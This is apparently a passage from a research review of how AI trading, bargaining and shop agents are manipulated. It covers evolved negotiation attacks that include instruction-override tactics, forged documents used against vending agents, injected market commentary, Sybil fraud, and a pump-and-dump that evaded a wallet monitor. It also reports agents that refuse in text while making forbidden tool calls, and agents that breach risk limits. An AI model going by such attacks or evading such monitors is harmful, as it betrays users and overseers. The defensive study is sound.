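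Huang and colleagues suggest that absurd stories may work because models learn to resist what fools people but not stories that a person would dismiss at once. Models learn from text that records the tricks people fall for, human raters decide what counts as a threat during training, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because nobody tried the strategies on human sellers. The team also reports that models resisted familiar tactics, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, but gives no loss rate for those tactics to compare with the 0.5%.

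That 0.5% is an average over strategies that nobody had selected for success. A dishonest buyer would keep using only the ones that worked.

### An opponent that learns only from its profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested an opponent that improves in this way. It is a copy of GPT-5.2 whose instructions come from a search program:

1. The program writes three variants of each set of instructions it is currently using.
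2. The opponent plays several games against the target with each variant.
3. The program keeps the four variants with the highest average profit and repeats the process, for five rounds in all.

The researchers use profit instead of a judge to score the results, so they don't have to define an attack and false alarms can't inflate the results. But the method works only where the outcome can be quantified, and profit alone doesn't distinguish deceit from hard bargaining.

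In the main game, two players have ten turns to agree how to split 100, and each pays a cost of 30 if they reach a deal. If the attacker gets u of the 100, then:

attacker's surplus = u − 30

target's surplus = (100 − u) − 30 = 70 − u

The two surpluses add up to 40 in every deal, and both players get zero if there is no deal. An even split gives each player 20. A mean attacker surplus above 40 therefore means that the target loses on average and would have done better to refuse every offer.

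Wang and colleagues played 20 games against each of six models with the original opponent and 20 with the improved one. They then gave each target a list of rules drawn from its losses and tested it again. The table shows the mean surplus in each case:

| Target | Attacker, before search | Attacker, after search | Target, after search | Target, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
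| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the attacker earned little more than the value of an even split. Only the attacker's instructions changed after that, so the targets' later losses are exploitation. GPT-OSS-120B did worst, accepting 5 of the 100 in every game.

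GPT-5.2 lost 13.10 per game on average against the improved attacker, which earned 39.10. The two means add up to 26, or 65% of the combined 40 that each deal yields, which fits 13 deals in 20 games. In those 13 deals the attacker earned about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20, roughly the result of a 90–10 split. For each of the other five models the means add up to exactly 40, so those models made a deal every time. GPT-5.2 was the only target that ever avoided a deal with the improved attacker, but the deals it did make were much worse than Kimi K2's.

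Some of these averages are imprecise because there were only 20 games per model. The paper presents its 95% intervals as ranges for the attacker's gain from the search, but they seem to be for the final surplus. For GPT-5.2, the interval runs from 25.28 to 52.92, so it is centred on 39.10, not on the gain of 18.85.

GPT-5 accepted a losing price in 0.5% of the coffee-bean negotiations, where the tricks were unselected, and GPT-5.2 probably did so in about 65% of the games with selected tricks. The models and the games also differ, so comparing the two rates gives only a rough measure of the effect of selection. But the gap is so large that a company whose agent rarely loses to unselected tricks should have little confidence that it will do as well against an opponent that learns.

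Wang and colleagues emphasise that their opponent relied mainly on negotiating tactics, such as false urgency and invented constraints, rather than on jailbreaks or planted instructions. But they sort the opponent's messages across four games into 21 groups, and in about half of these the opponent poses as an official or tells the target to ignore its instructions. Some groups are ordinary bargaining, including an offer to split the money evenly. The losses therefore come from a mixture of counterparty manipulation and something very close to prompt injection, and the profit figures don't show how much each contributed.

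### Auctions, sales and shared projects

The same opponent also learned to exploit the six models in three other games. Each cell gives its mean surplus before and after the search:

| Target | Auction | Sale | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.20 → 29.15 | 29.10 → 60.26 | 14.50 → 70.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.49 → 20.49 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.00 → 45.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.80 → 24.05 | 24.55 → 48.50 | 17.25 → 39.00 |
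| GLM-4.6 | 9.15 → 27.60 | 24.80 → 45.25 | 16.00 → 37.75 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.68 → 40.50 | 19.75 → 30.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.62 → 16.80 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.50 → 31.30 |

In the auction, each side makes one secret bid for an item worth 30 to it, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. A surplus of 29.15 means the attacker won almost every time with a bid close to zero. GPT-OSS-120B lost no money, because the losing bidder pays nothing, but it could have won the item by bidding a little more.

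In the sale, the attacker is the buyer. The item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer, so there is again 40 to share. The attacker's surplus exceeded 40 against five of the six models, which means those models sold below cost on average, although Kimi K2's result is close enough to 40 to be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B sold for an average of about 20 or less.

In the shared project game, both players secretly contribute to a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. If the contributions fall short, both get their money back. Two models lost money on average. GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole 100 in every game while the attacker paid nothing, so it lost 30 each time. Attacker averages below 40 don't show that the other targets gained, because games without an agreement also lower the average, as they did in GPT-5.2's bargaining.

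### Do rules drawn from past losses help?

To produce the rules, Wang and colleagues selected each model's most damaging games and asked the same model to summarise its mistakes in a short list. They put the list at the start of the model's prompt and changed nothing else. In the bargaining game, all six models went from an average loss to an average gain, but the largest average gain was 9.30, less than half of the 20 that an even split would bring. Average results also became positive in the sale and the shared project. In the auction, the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any game.

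All these results come from static tests, which used the same attacker that had supplied the examples for the rules. Nasr and colleagues showed that protective prompts can fail badly once an attacker adapts to them. Wang and colleagues mention that the protected models also did well in most settings against attackers that had been optimised again, but they call this evidence preliminary, give no figures, and say that a minority of cases needed further rounds of training. The rules are therefore an easy way to repair known weaknesses, but their value against a new attacker remains uncertain.

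Huang and colleagues had not tested a defence when they published, but they doubt that people can write adequate rules, because they would have to imagine each trick first. The profit-driven search partly overcomes this problem by finding tricks automatically, though only those its own model can generate.

Ordinary software can prevent the worst losses more simply. The bargaining agents had a known cost of 30, so one line of code that rejected any smaller share would have prevented every loss, whatever the opponent said. The same kind of check would work in the sale and the shared project. However, it can't get the agent a fair share of the gains, and it needs a reliable figure for what the deal is worth. A seller usually knows its costs, but Maria may not know that a particular washing machine is worth only £350 to her.

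### Shops run by agents

In real trials, customers can talk to an agent for weeks. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lasted about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling metal cubes far below cost.

In the second phase, the company used newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also let the agent see what it had paid for each item and made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. After these changes, the agent rarely made a loss over a week. But the company added no new defences against manipulation, and the agent was still easy to trick. One employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organisation had voted on a name for the shop's chief executive, and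 the agent ended up announcing that a member of staff had won the job.

The actual chief executive was a second agent that Anthropic had added to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Some of this improvement may have come from employees starting to tire of asking for discounts. However, the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It was a poor check because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from training them to be helpful, which made them deal with customers like a friend who wants to be nice.

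In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the system for three weeks. The newspaper's Joanna Stern described the trial in an article reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version, with Sonnet 3.7, refused unreasonable requests until nearly 70 journalists joined the conversation. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it declared a day of free goods. Another got it to cut all prices to zero by citing an invented company rule. The system also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

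According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase. A purchase limit does not prevent losses from sales when an agent sets its own prices at zero.

The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent, resisted for a while. Then a journalist produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended for-profit sales and the chief executive's power to approve decisions. Both agents accepted this and made everything free again.

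Sonnet 4.5 was also the most resistant model in the simulated market, where no manipulation had much effect on it. The simulated businesses had one fixed description each, while the journalists could watch the agent's replies, try again and forge documents to suit its situation. Anthropic and Andon Labs said that the long message history may have made the newspaper's agent lose track of its goals, and Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than the one its customers use. The newspaper's trial is good evidence that persistent people can exploit such an agent, but it can't provide a failure rate.

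Huang and colleagues cite the same trial as an example of absurd tricks that a human seller would have dismissed. That description fits the Soviet vending machine better than the forged minutes. The minutes are a familiar kind of fraud and might also deceive a new employee, at least until the employee asked a manager.

More recently, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, in April 2026. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the shop's agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could spend up to $100,000 and was told to make a profit. The agent hired two people but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) passed on a report from the news site SFGATE that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

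Andon Market's problems can be explained without cheating, and incompetence may not explain all of them either. The rent alone is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), and the founders never expected the shop to make much money. A shop without customers also gives people little opportunity to cheat it, so Andon Market offers little evidence on whether newer models cope better with dishonest customers.

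## What happens when prices, listings or other agents are the source of the attack?

In a market, one agent's price or message becomes another agent's input, so an attack on one agent can change what the others do. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated markets. False commentary and fake sellers did damage in these simulations, though sometimes less than the studies' summaries suggest.

### How one sentence can lower everyone's prices

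Suppose the shop that sells Maria's washing machine lets an agent set its prices. The agent reads rivals' recent prices and perhaps a line of market commentary from a data supplier. Lee and Park (*Market Signal Injection*, 2026) tested what happens when a rival alters this material without adding any instructions. The rival might do this through a company that formats price data or writes commentary, although they have no evidence that anyone does so in real markets.

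They simulated markets with two or three identical firms, each with a cost of $1.00 per unit. All firms set their prices at the same time in each of 300 rounds. Firm i's share of customers depends on its price pᵢ and on every firm's price pⱼ:

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ) / 0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ) / 0.25))

The 2 is the product's quality, and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. The agents received this formula and its numbers, so they could learn nothing new about demand from commentary.

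If two firms each choose the best price given the other's, both charge about $1.47 and earn 22.3 cents per round. If they act as a cartel, they charge $1.92 and earn 33.7 cents. Lee and Park report results on an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the cartel profit:

Δ = (average profit − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3)

The most damaging change was a single sentence describing a stagnant market with weakening demand. The table converts the index for two-firm markets back into cents. Each profit is the average for both firms over the last 50 rounds.

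| Model | Profit, no attack | Profit, with the sentence | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.6 | −21.7 | −3.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | −23.0 | −2.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0 | −21.0 | −2.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.3 | −6.0 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.9 | 1.3 | −1.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.2 | 0.3 | −1.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.7 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.0 | 0.0 | −0.35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.04 |
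| GPT-4o mini | 29.1 | 0.0 | −2.54 |
| GPT-4o | 29.3 | 0.8 | −2.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.5 | 17.6 | −1.13 |

Lee and Park conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust. This is true of the change in the index, but that change depends on how much profit a model had to lose. Gemma 2 27B's index hardly changed because the model was already selling close to cost. Profits differ more clearly by size, with the four smallest open models selling at a loss and the five larger ones falling only to about zero profit. A loss of more than 20 cents a round would require both firms to charge about 55 cents, close to the lowest price the simulator allows.

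The sentence reached only one firm, but the others followed its prices down. Rivals' prices moved 83% to 99% as far as the target's in two-firm markets, and 65% to 99% as far in three-firm markets. In the two-firm market, a profit-maximising rival would follow a small price cut only about 42% of the way. It would also never charge less than $1.25, because its best price is 1 + 0.25/(1 − q), where q is its own share of customers.

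This makes the attack less attractive to a competitor, whose own agent would join the price war. The attacker would have to stop its agent from following the price cuts and then outlast the target. Lee and Park discuss predatory pricing of this kind, but no firm can leave their simulated market. A large customer would have a simpler motive, since it would benefit from lower prices immediately.

To check whether the sentence's meaning mattered, the researchers tried three neutral sentences on three models. None of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant effect. The evidence on number formats and the order of entries is much weaker. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the format raised the index by 1.28 on average, and reordering raised it by 0.99. But the same model's index with no attack differed by more than either effect between the main experiment (−1.19) and the later control runs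 (+0.79).

Some features of real markets would reduce the damage seen in these results, and others would increase it. A manager would probably notice an agent selling at half of cost long before the three-hundredth round. But real firms don't know their exact demand, so they need market news and have more reason to believe a false report.

### Cleaning the input or limiting the price

Lee and Park tested two protections. Input cleaning deletes the line of commentary and standardises some number formats. Price limits require the target to charge at least its cost, stay between $1.00 and $2.50, and change its price by no more than 15% per round. The agent receives the limits as instructions, and software corrects any price that breaks them.

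Cleaning worked better than price limits. Under attack, the four small models made average profits of 6 to 26 cents with cleaning and 1 to 3 cents with price limits. The three commercial models made 23 to 29 cents with cleaning and 4 to 10 cents with price limits. Haiku 4.5 made less with price limits (9.8 cents) than with no protection.

The limits slow a fall in price but don't prevent it. An agent can go from $1.47 to $1.00 in only three rounds, then sell at cost for the rest of the simulation. The bargaining rule against loss-making deals has a similar weakness, since it prevents a loss but doesn't secure a fair profit. The limits also affect customers when there is no attack. They raised Qwen2.5 7B's index from −1.52 to +0.84, which is close to cartel profits.

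The researchers then wrote three new sentences meant to undermine the price limits. The table gives average profits in cents, with the limits in place:

| Commentary | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Original sentence | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Reference price is out of date | 1.6 | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| Fixed reference prices lose customers | 1.7 | 1.4 | 26.4 |
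| Textbook calculations seldom hold | 33.2 | 30.5 | 30.0 |

None of the adaptive sentences did more damage than the original, but they were a weak test. The researchers wrote them by hand and did not revise them in response to results. The sentences also attack an equilibrium estimate or fixed reference price, while the published instructions for the price limits contain only the three rules. An automated search would probably find a more damaging sentence.

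Lee and Park didn't test an adaptive attack on input cleaning. Their program finds commentary by its label, so it would miss the same claim in another part of the input. It also deletes accurate news, which does no harm in a simulation with fixed demand but could lose a real shop money. In a separate test, Lee and Park could tell from four models' internal activations whether the commentary was present. A detector based on these activations might help a company find commentary in unexpected places, but it can't show whether the commentary is false.

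### Price wars without an attacker

Agents can also drive prices below cost without being manipulated. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms selling one product for 365 days. Each customer compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had only three runs, so these rates represent 13, 10 and 0 firms out of 15.

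Instructions to hold prices above cost helped when customers could see only one firm at a time. When customers could see all five, at least 65% of firms failed for every model, even if every firm had the instructions. The design makes failure fairly easy, since the products are identical and each firm pays a daily tax of 5% of its cash. Real firms can often compete on quality or service rather than price. Still, the result means that an investigator can't treat a price collapse among agents as proof of an attack.

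### One fraudster with many names

When Maria's assistant compares 12 sellers, several of them may be the same person. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Karten and colleagues simulated one in a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. In each of 50 rounds, a buyer sees up to five listings, with a description, a price and usually the seller's reputation, and may buy one car. The buyer's surplus is:

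surplus = quality × $50,000 − price

Quality runs from 0.1 for a poor car to 1.0. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a poor car described as excellent loses $40,000. One language model acts as a fraudster, controlling several of the sellers and giving each a different writing style. A seller's reputation is the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When a fake seller's reputation falls below 0.3, the fraudster closes the account and opens a new one with a reputation of 0.8.

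Karten and colleagues tested buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. When the fraudster controlled three fake sellers, or 25% of sellers, it took less than 5% of all revenue. When it controlled nine, or 75% of sellers, it took 10% to 17%, so buyers avoided most of the fraud in both cases. The paper's claim that models "largely fail to self-regulate" fits the price wars better than it fits these buyers.

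Purchases also fell, from about ten bids a round with three fake sellers to six with nine fake sellers. The remaining buyers may have become more suspicious, or found too little to buy from the three honest sellers. In a test with six fake sellers and Gemini buyers, telling the buyers to compare each car's price with its claimed quality and the seller's reputation reduced the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30%.

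The team then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, and the number of fake sellers rose from three to about seven as the model improved. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92% with training, and its rate of purchases from fake sellers was 11%. Its rate of purchases from honest sellers varied between 17% and 33% during training, so it was cautious but still took part in the market. The four-point gain in detection comes from a single training run and is small compared with the starting rate of 88%.

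The more striking result is the model's overall score, which rose from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. The score averages four parts:

score = ¼ × [(1 − bankruptcy rate)(1 − price volatility) + (detection rate)(1 − fraudulent purchase rate) + market survival rate + profit]

The next best model, Hermes 3, has 405 billion parameters and scored 0.72. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. Size didn't predict the score even among untrained models, since Mistral 7B scored 0.57 and Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.18.

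Only one of the four parts measures fraud, so these comparisons are weak evidence of which models are hardest to defraud. The trained model's advantage probably comes mostly from the price wars, where the survival rate of firms in training rose from 21% to 87%. Their competitors' survival rate also rose, from zero to 68%, because the trained firms stopped undercutting them.

The 9-billion-parameter model was trained in the simulations used to score it, unlike its larger competitors. Its training opponents were copies of the original model that stayed fixed as it learned. Karten and colleagues also scale each part of the score to the best model tested, so adding another model can change every result. They have good evidence that training for a particular market can matter more than size in that market, but they haven't tested the model in a different one.

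A real marketplace may check identities, hold payments or refund buyers, which would make this fraud less profitable. But a real fraudster could improve the listings after each failure, while the simulated one followed a fixed rule for replacing accounts.

### A manipulation made of acceptable steps

Payment checks usually judge one request at a time, as do purchase mandates and limits on single payments. A manipulator can get around them by dividing a scheme into steps that each look acceptable. In a pump-and-dump, for example, someone buys a large amount of a cheap asset, promotes it, and sells it to people who believed the promotion. Each of these steps is an ordinary activity on its own.

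Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, put ten agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated cryptocurrency exchange for 72 rounds. The agents could trade, exchange messages and launch their own tokens. In four of the eight runs, a wallet program used a language model to allow, flag or block each financial request. A flag recorded a suspicion but did not stop the request.

One run followed this course:

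1. In round 1, an agent called GoldenWhale created a token and told another agent, CryptoGuru, that it held over 70% of the supply. It asked CryptoGuru to promote the token. The wallet flagged the launch.
2. In round 2, CryptoGuru bought some of the token, publicly predicted that its price would rise three to five times, and privately planned to sell in round 5. A small trader, HappyTrader, read the promotion and spent about $4,000 on the token. The wallet allowed that purchase.
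3. In round 3, GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru tried to sell. The wallet blocked both requests, but both agents announced that they had sold. HappyTrader then sold half of its tokens.
4. In rounds 49 to 52, GoldenWhale made four more attempts to sell, and the wallet blocked them all.
5. In round 53, the wallet flagged GoldenWhale's next request but didn't block it. By the end of the round, all 35 million of its tokens were gone and it had about $17,000 more in cash.

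The reviewing model saw the requesting agent's recent history and up to five of its own messages. It didn't see the agent's inbox or the conversation among the other agents, so it couldn't connect the promotion with HappyTrader's purchase and GoldenWhale's sale. It blocked 45.8% of the requests it classed as part of a pump-and-dump, but only 11.2% of those it classed as coordinated manipulation. The same model chose both the category and the verdict, so these percentages are not detection rates.

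Across the four runs, the wallet blocked 503 of 5,435 requests. The blocks may still have reduced the manipulator's profit. In the simulations with rising prices, GoldenWhale's portfolio grew by 5.2% and 8.5% with the wallet check and by 28.0% and 65.1% without it. This difference is suggestive at best, because each condition had only two runs and the portfolio values came from slightly different moments in each round.

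The study also doesn't show that anyone lost money. HappyTrader's cash fell from $8,990 to $4,990 when it bought and rose to $9,130 when it sold half, so it had apparently recovered its whole outlay by round 3. Li and colleagues call the sequence a pattern of manipulation but don't claim that it had a victim. The logs aren't enough to establish that GoldenWhale's flagged request was the one that sold its tokens.

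The agents' instructions assigned them roles as manipulators, described the launch, promotion and sale, and suggested the token's name. The study therefore tests the wallet check, not how often agents would choose to manipulate a market. A real exchange can compare trades across accounts, which this wallet couldn't, but it may not be able to see private messages on other services. Li and colleagues suggest that a check should treat a blocked request as evidence when assessing later ones. In this case, the five earlier blocks would have been a strong reason to stop the request in round 53.

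### Messages that pass from agent to agent

A check on payments also doesn't cover messages, and a message can itself be an attack. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* describes tests on a sandboxed internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for one person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. They could use forums, private messages, a marketplace and a reputation system. A timer activated each agent periodically, so an attack could continue after the attacker had stopped.

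Huang and colleagues later wrote that single malicious messages had spread through more than 100 agents, used more than 100 model calls and circulated for over twelve minutes. The number of agents is doubtful because each agent needs at least one call to read and forward a message, so a little over 100 calls would barely be enough to reach them all once. A secondhand summary, copilot-autogent's *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, reports that the message reached all six agents in a test group, that each disclosed private data and forwarded the message to another agent, and that the message then circulated again until the agents reached their limits on actions. The figure of 100 agents may have come from the size of the platform or the number of calls.

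A chain of six agents shows that an attack can spread without further help from the attacker, but not how often it would. Tests of single agents would miss this, and Microsoft Research concludes that an individual agent's reliability doesn't predict how a network will behave. It also reports that a few agents adopted cautious behaviour that limited the spread of attacks. Limits on the number of actions helped too, by eventually stopping the loop.

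### Questions about real cryptocurrency markets

The CAIA benchmark uses real market information instead of a simulation. In *When Hallucination Costs Millions*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (October 2025) collected 178 questions from cryptocurrency users, such as where funds had moved. They gave 17 models access to 23 tools, including web search and services that read public blockchain records. GPT-5 did best, answering 67.4% correctly by majority vote over five runs. Without tools, no model exceeded 28%.

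Dai and colleagues compare GPT-5's result with an average of 80% for 16 junior analysts. But the analysts answered only a tenth of the questions, or about 18, so their average could be off by up to 18 percentage points either way. The 12.6-point gap is therefore weak evidence that people do better.

The models used Google or Twitter search for 55.5% of their tool calls and specialised blockchain tools for 35.6%. All 17 models failed a question about how many tokens a particular platform had launched in a month, although a single query to a data service would have answered it. They searched the web instead and based their answers on outdated blog posts and social media speculation. Someone who wanted to mislead these agents could publish false figures on web pages, which is much easier than altering blockchain records.

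The benchmark can't measure how often that happens, because Dai and colleagues planted no false information and didn't compare the results with those from a trustworthy version of the web. Some answers must have been wrong because the questions were hard. The agents also made no trades, so the "millions" in the title refers to what such mistakes might cost. Mistakes are especially serious in real cryptocurrency markets because transactions are generally irreversible. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 39.3% of the questions correctly on its first run and 62.4% at least once in five runs, but only the first figure is relevant to a payment that can't be reversed.

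### Agents that look robust because they do nothing

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark in which agents trade with simulated money at historical cryptocurrency prices. It tested 12 models on the original prices and on three altered versions. The first added random noise, the second added noise, altered trends and false breakouts, and the third added false signals aimed at common trading strategies. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine total return, return relative to risk, the share of winning trades, and the largest fall in value.

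| Model | Original prices | Random noise | Altered trends | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Seven other models | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |

The seven models at the bottom look robust because manipulation hardly changed their scores. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these agents made very few trades, or bought once and held, so false signals had little chance to mislead them. The abstract puts eight of 13 models in this group, apparently because it counts one model a second time with extended reasoning switched on. That setting raised the model's score for finding financial information by 26 points but its trading score by only 0.3.

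Yuan and colleagues inferred the inaction from the flat scores and published no trade counts. The inference is plausible, because seven models with different trading strategies would be unlikely to score within 0.6 points of one another on the original prices. The paper describes GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 as stable active traders, but their scores on the original prices are within 0.4 points of one another, so by the same reasoning they may also have followed a simple fixed strategy.

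Gemma 3 27B had the best trading score and also the largest drop, which would fit an agent that actually responded to prices. However, it lost far more under random noise than under signals designed to deceive it. The trading test had only six tasks across the four sets of prices, and each model ran once, so a single lucky or unlucky trade could explain much of Gemma's result.

Inaction can distort other measures of safety as well. In Li and colleagues' exchange, every agent had to make at least one financial request per round. In both runs with falling prices and the wallet check, the share of requests that the wallet flagged or blocked fell from about half early on to about a fifth by the end, while fee collection rose to between 61% and 72% of all requests. The agents had mostly switched to a harmless routine, so the lower rate is poor evidence that they handled risky trades more safely.

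An agent should sometimes refuse to trade, for instance when it has good reason to think prices are false. An agent that can do this would trade normally on the original prices and hold back on the manipulated ones. The seven low-scoring models show no sign of this ability, because they did just as poorly on the original prices. Testers could check this directly by publishing the number of trades and the score of a simple program that never trades.

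## Does robustness in chat predict robustness in economic settings?

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat is somewhat less likely to carry it out when it has tools. Refusal in chat is much weaker evidence that the model will get a sound deal from a dishonest seller.

Suppose the company behind Maria's shopping assistant chose its model because it refuses almost every harmful request in chat. The company infers that the model will also resist exploitation when it handles her money. That inference relies on five assumptions:

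- An observer can recognise a failure in the text.
- The attacker is the user.
- Refusing is safe and costs little.
- Each trial is separate from the others.
- A loss doesn't spread beyond the agent that made the mistake.

All five are roughly true of a jailbreak test that sends single messages. They are much less true of a market.

### The same models with and without tools

Early evidence of a gap between chatbots and agents came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and from a 2024 study of browser agents by Kumar and colleagues. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) recount AgentHarm's finding that models were "surprisingly compliant" with such tasks. They also report that a browser agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful aims, although it refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the browser agent, so the browser may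 not explain the whole difference.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested which parts of an agent's setup affect refusals, using AgentHarm's tasks on three small and medium-sized open models. Presenting the model as an agent made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 94.1% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 96.3% with the agent framing. The models refused less often when they had access to tools, and less often still when the prompt asked them to act through those tools.

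Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made a closer comparison. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions for chat and for agents with tools, including tools that place trades and send wire transfers. A program then checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions. The last column of the table follows from their published rates:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
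|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

For all five models, a refusal in chat made an unsafe call less likely, but the effect was small for Qwen3-14B. A model's refusal rate in chat (first column) is also a poor guide to its rate of unsafe calls (second column). Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, yet Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe calls.

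The versions for agents also mentioned specific tools, so Gupta and colleagues can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. A safety reminder in the system prompt helped every model. For Gemma, it cut the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3%, but for Qwen, only from 63% to 39%.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a smaller gap in models that accept images as well as text. With tools, the rate at which models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 66.3% to 71.2% for AdaReasoner, a small open model. A chat test would have understated the failure rate of both models, but it would have identified the safer one.

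Other rankings don't carry over from chat to tool use. In Cisco's jailbreak tests, single harmful messages succeeded far more often against Grok 4.1 Fast than against GPT-5.2. Cartagena and Teixeira gave both models tools and sent them requests for protected data, most disguised by a jailbreak. GPT-5.2 made no forbidden tool calls in 31% of runs, and Grok made none in 33%. In the financial scenarios, the figures were 26% for GPT-5.2 and 43% for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 80% overall, as its developer's record in chat would suggest.

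These two tests used different requests, and Cartagena and Teixeira used only seven jailbreak scenarios in finance, so the gap between Grok and GPT-5.2 in finance is uncertain. Still, a buyer who relied on the chat results would have expected GPT-5.2 to be far safer than Grok.

None of these studies tests whether refusals in chat predict losses to a dishonest counterparty. Gupta and colleagues come closest because they include financial tools, but their attacker is a user who asks for something harmful. We therefore have to judge the company's inference mostly by how well its assumptions fit a market.

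### A loss may not appear in the text

Chat tests judge a model's text, but an agent can cause harm through its tool calls even when its text is harmless or a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira saw this in all six models they tested. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 7% of refusals came with such a call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found a similar pattern in open models, where 33.6% of harmful calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn.

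A program that inspects tool calls can catch these failures because someone has listed the forbidden actions in advance. No such list would flag the purchase of Maria's overpriced washing machine, because she had authorised it. To recognise the loss, a tester would need to know what the machine was worth to her, and that information is in neither the conversation nor the tool call.

### Pressure without a harmful request

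Chat tests usually measure whether a model will refuse a user who asks for something harmful. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) also tests pressure from other sources. Its benchmark has 828 cases in which an agent trades, sets wages, gives financial advice or runs part of an online platform. Each decision comes in three versions: the user asks the agent to break a rule, someone else such as a manager or client pressures it, or the agent has only a performance target.

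The contrast was greatest for a rule that limits how much of a risky asset a portfolio may hold. When the user asked for a breach, none of the eight models exceeded the limit, so a test of refusals would have given them all a perfect score. When the models had only a target for returns, two exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their trades, and two others did so more than 30% of the time.

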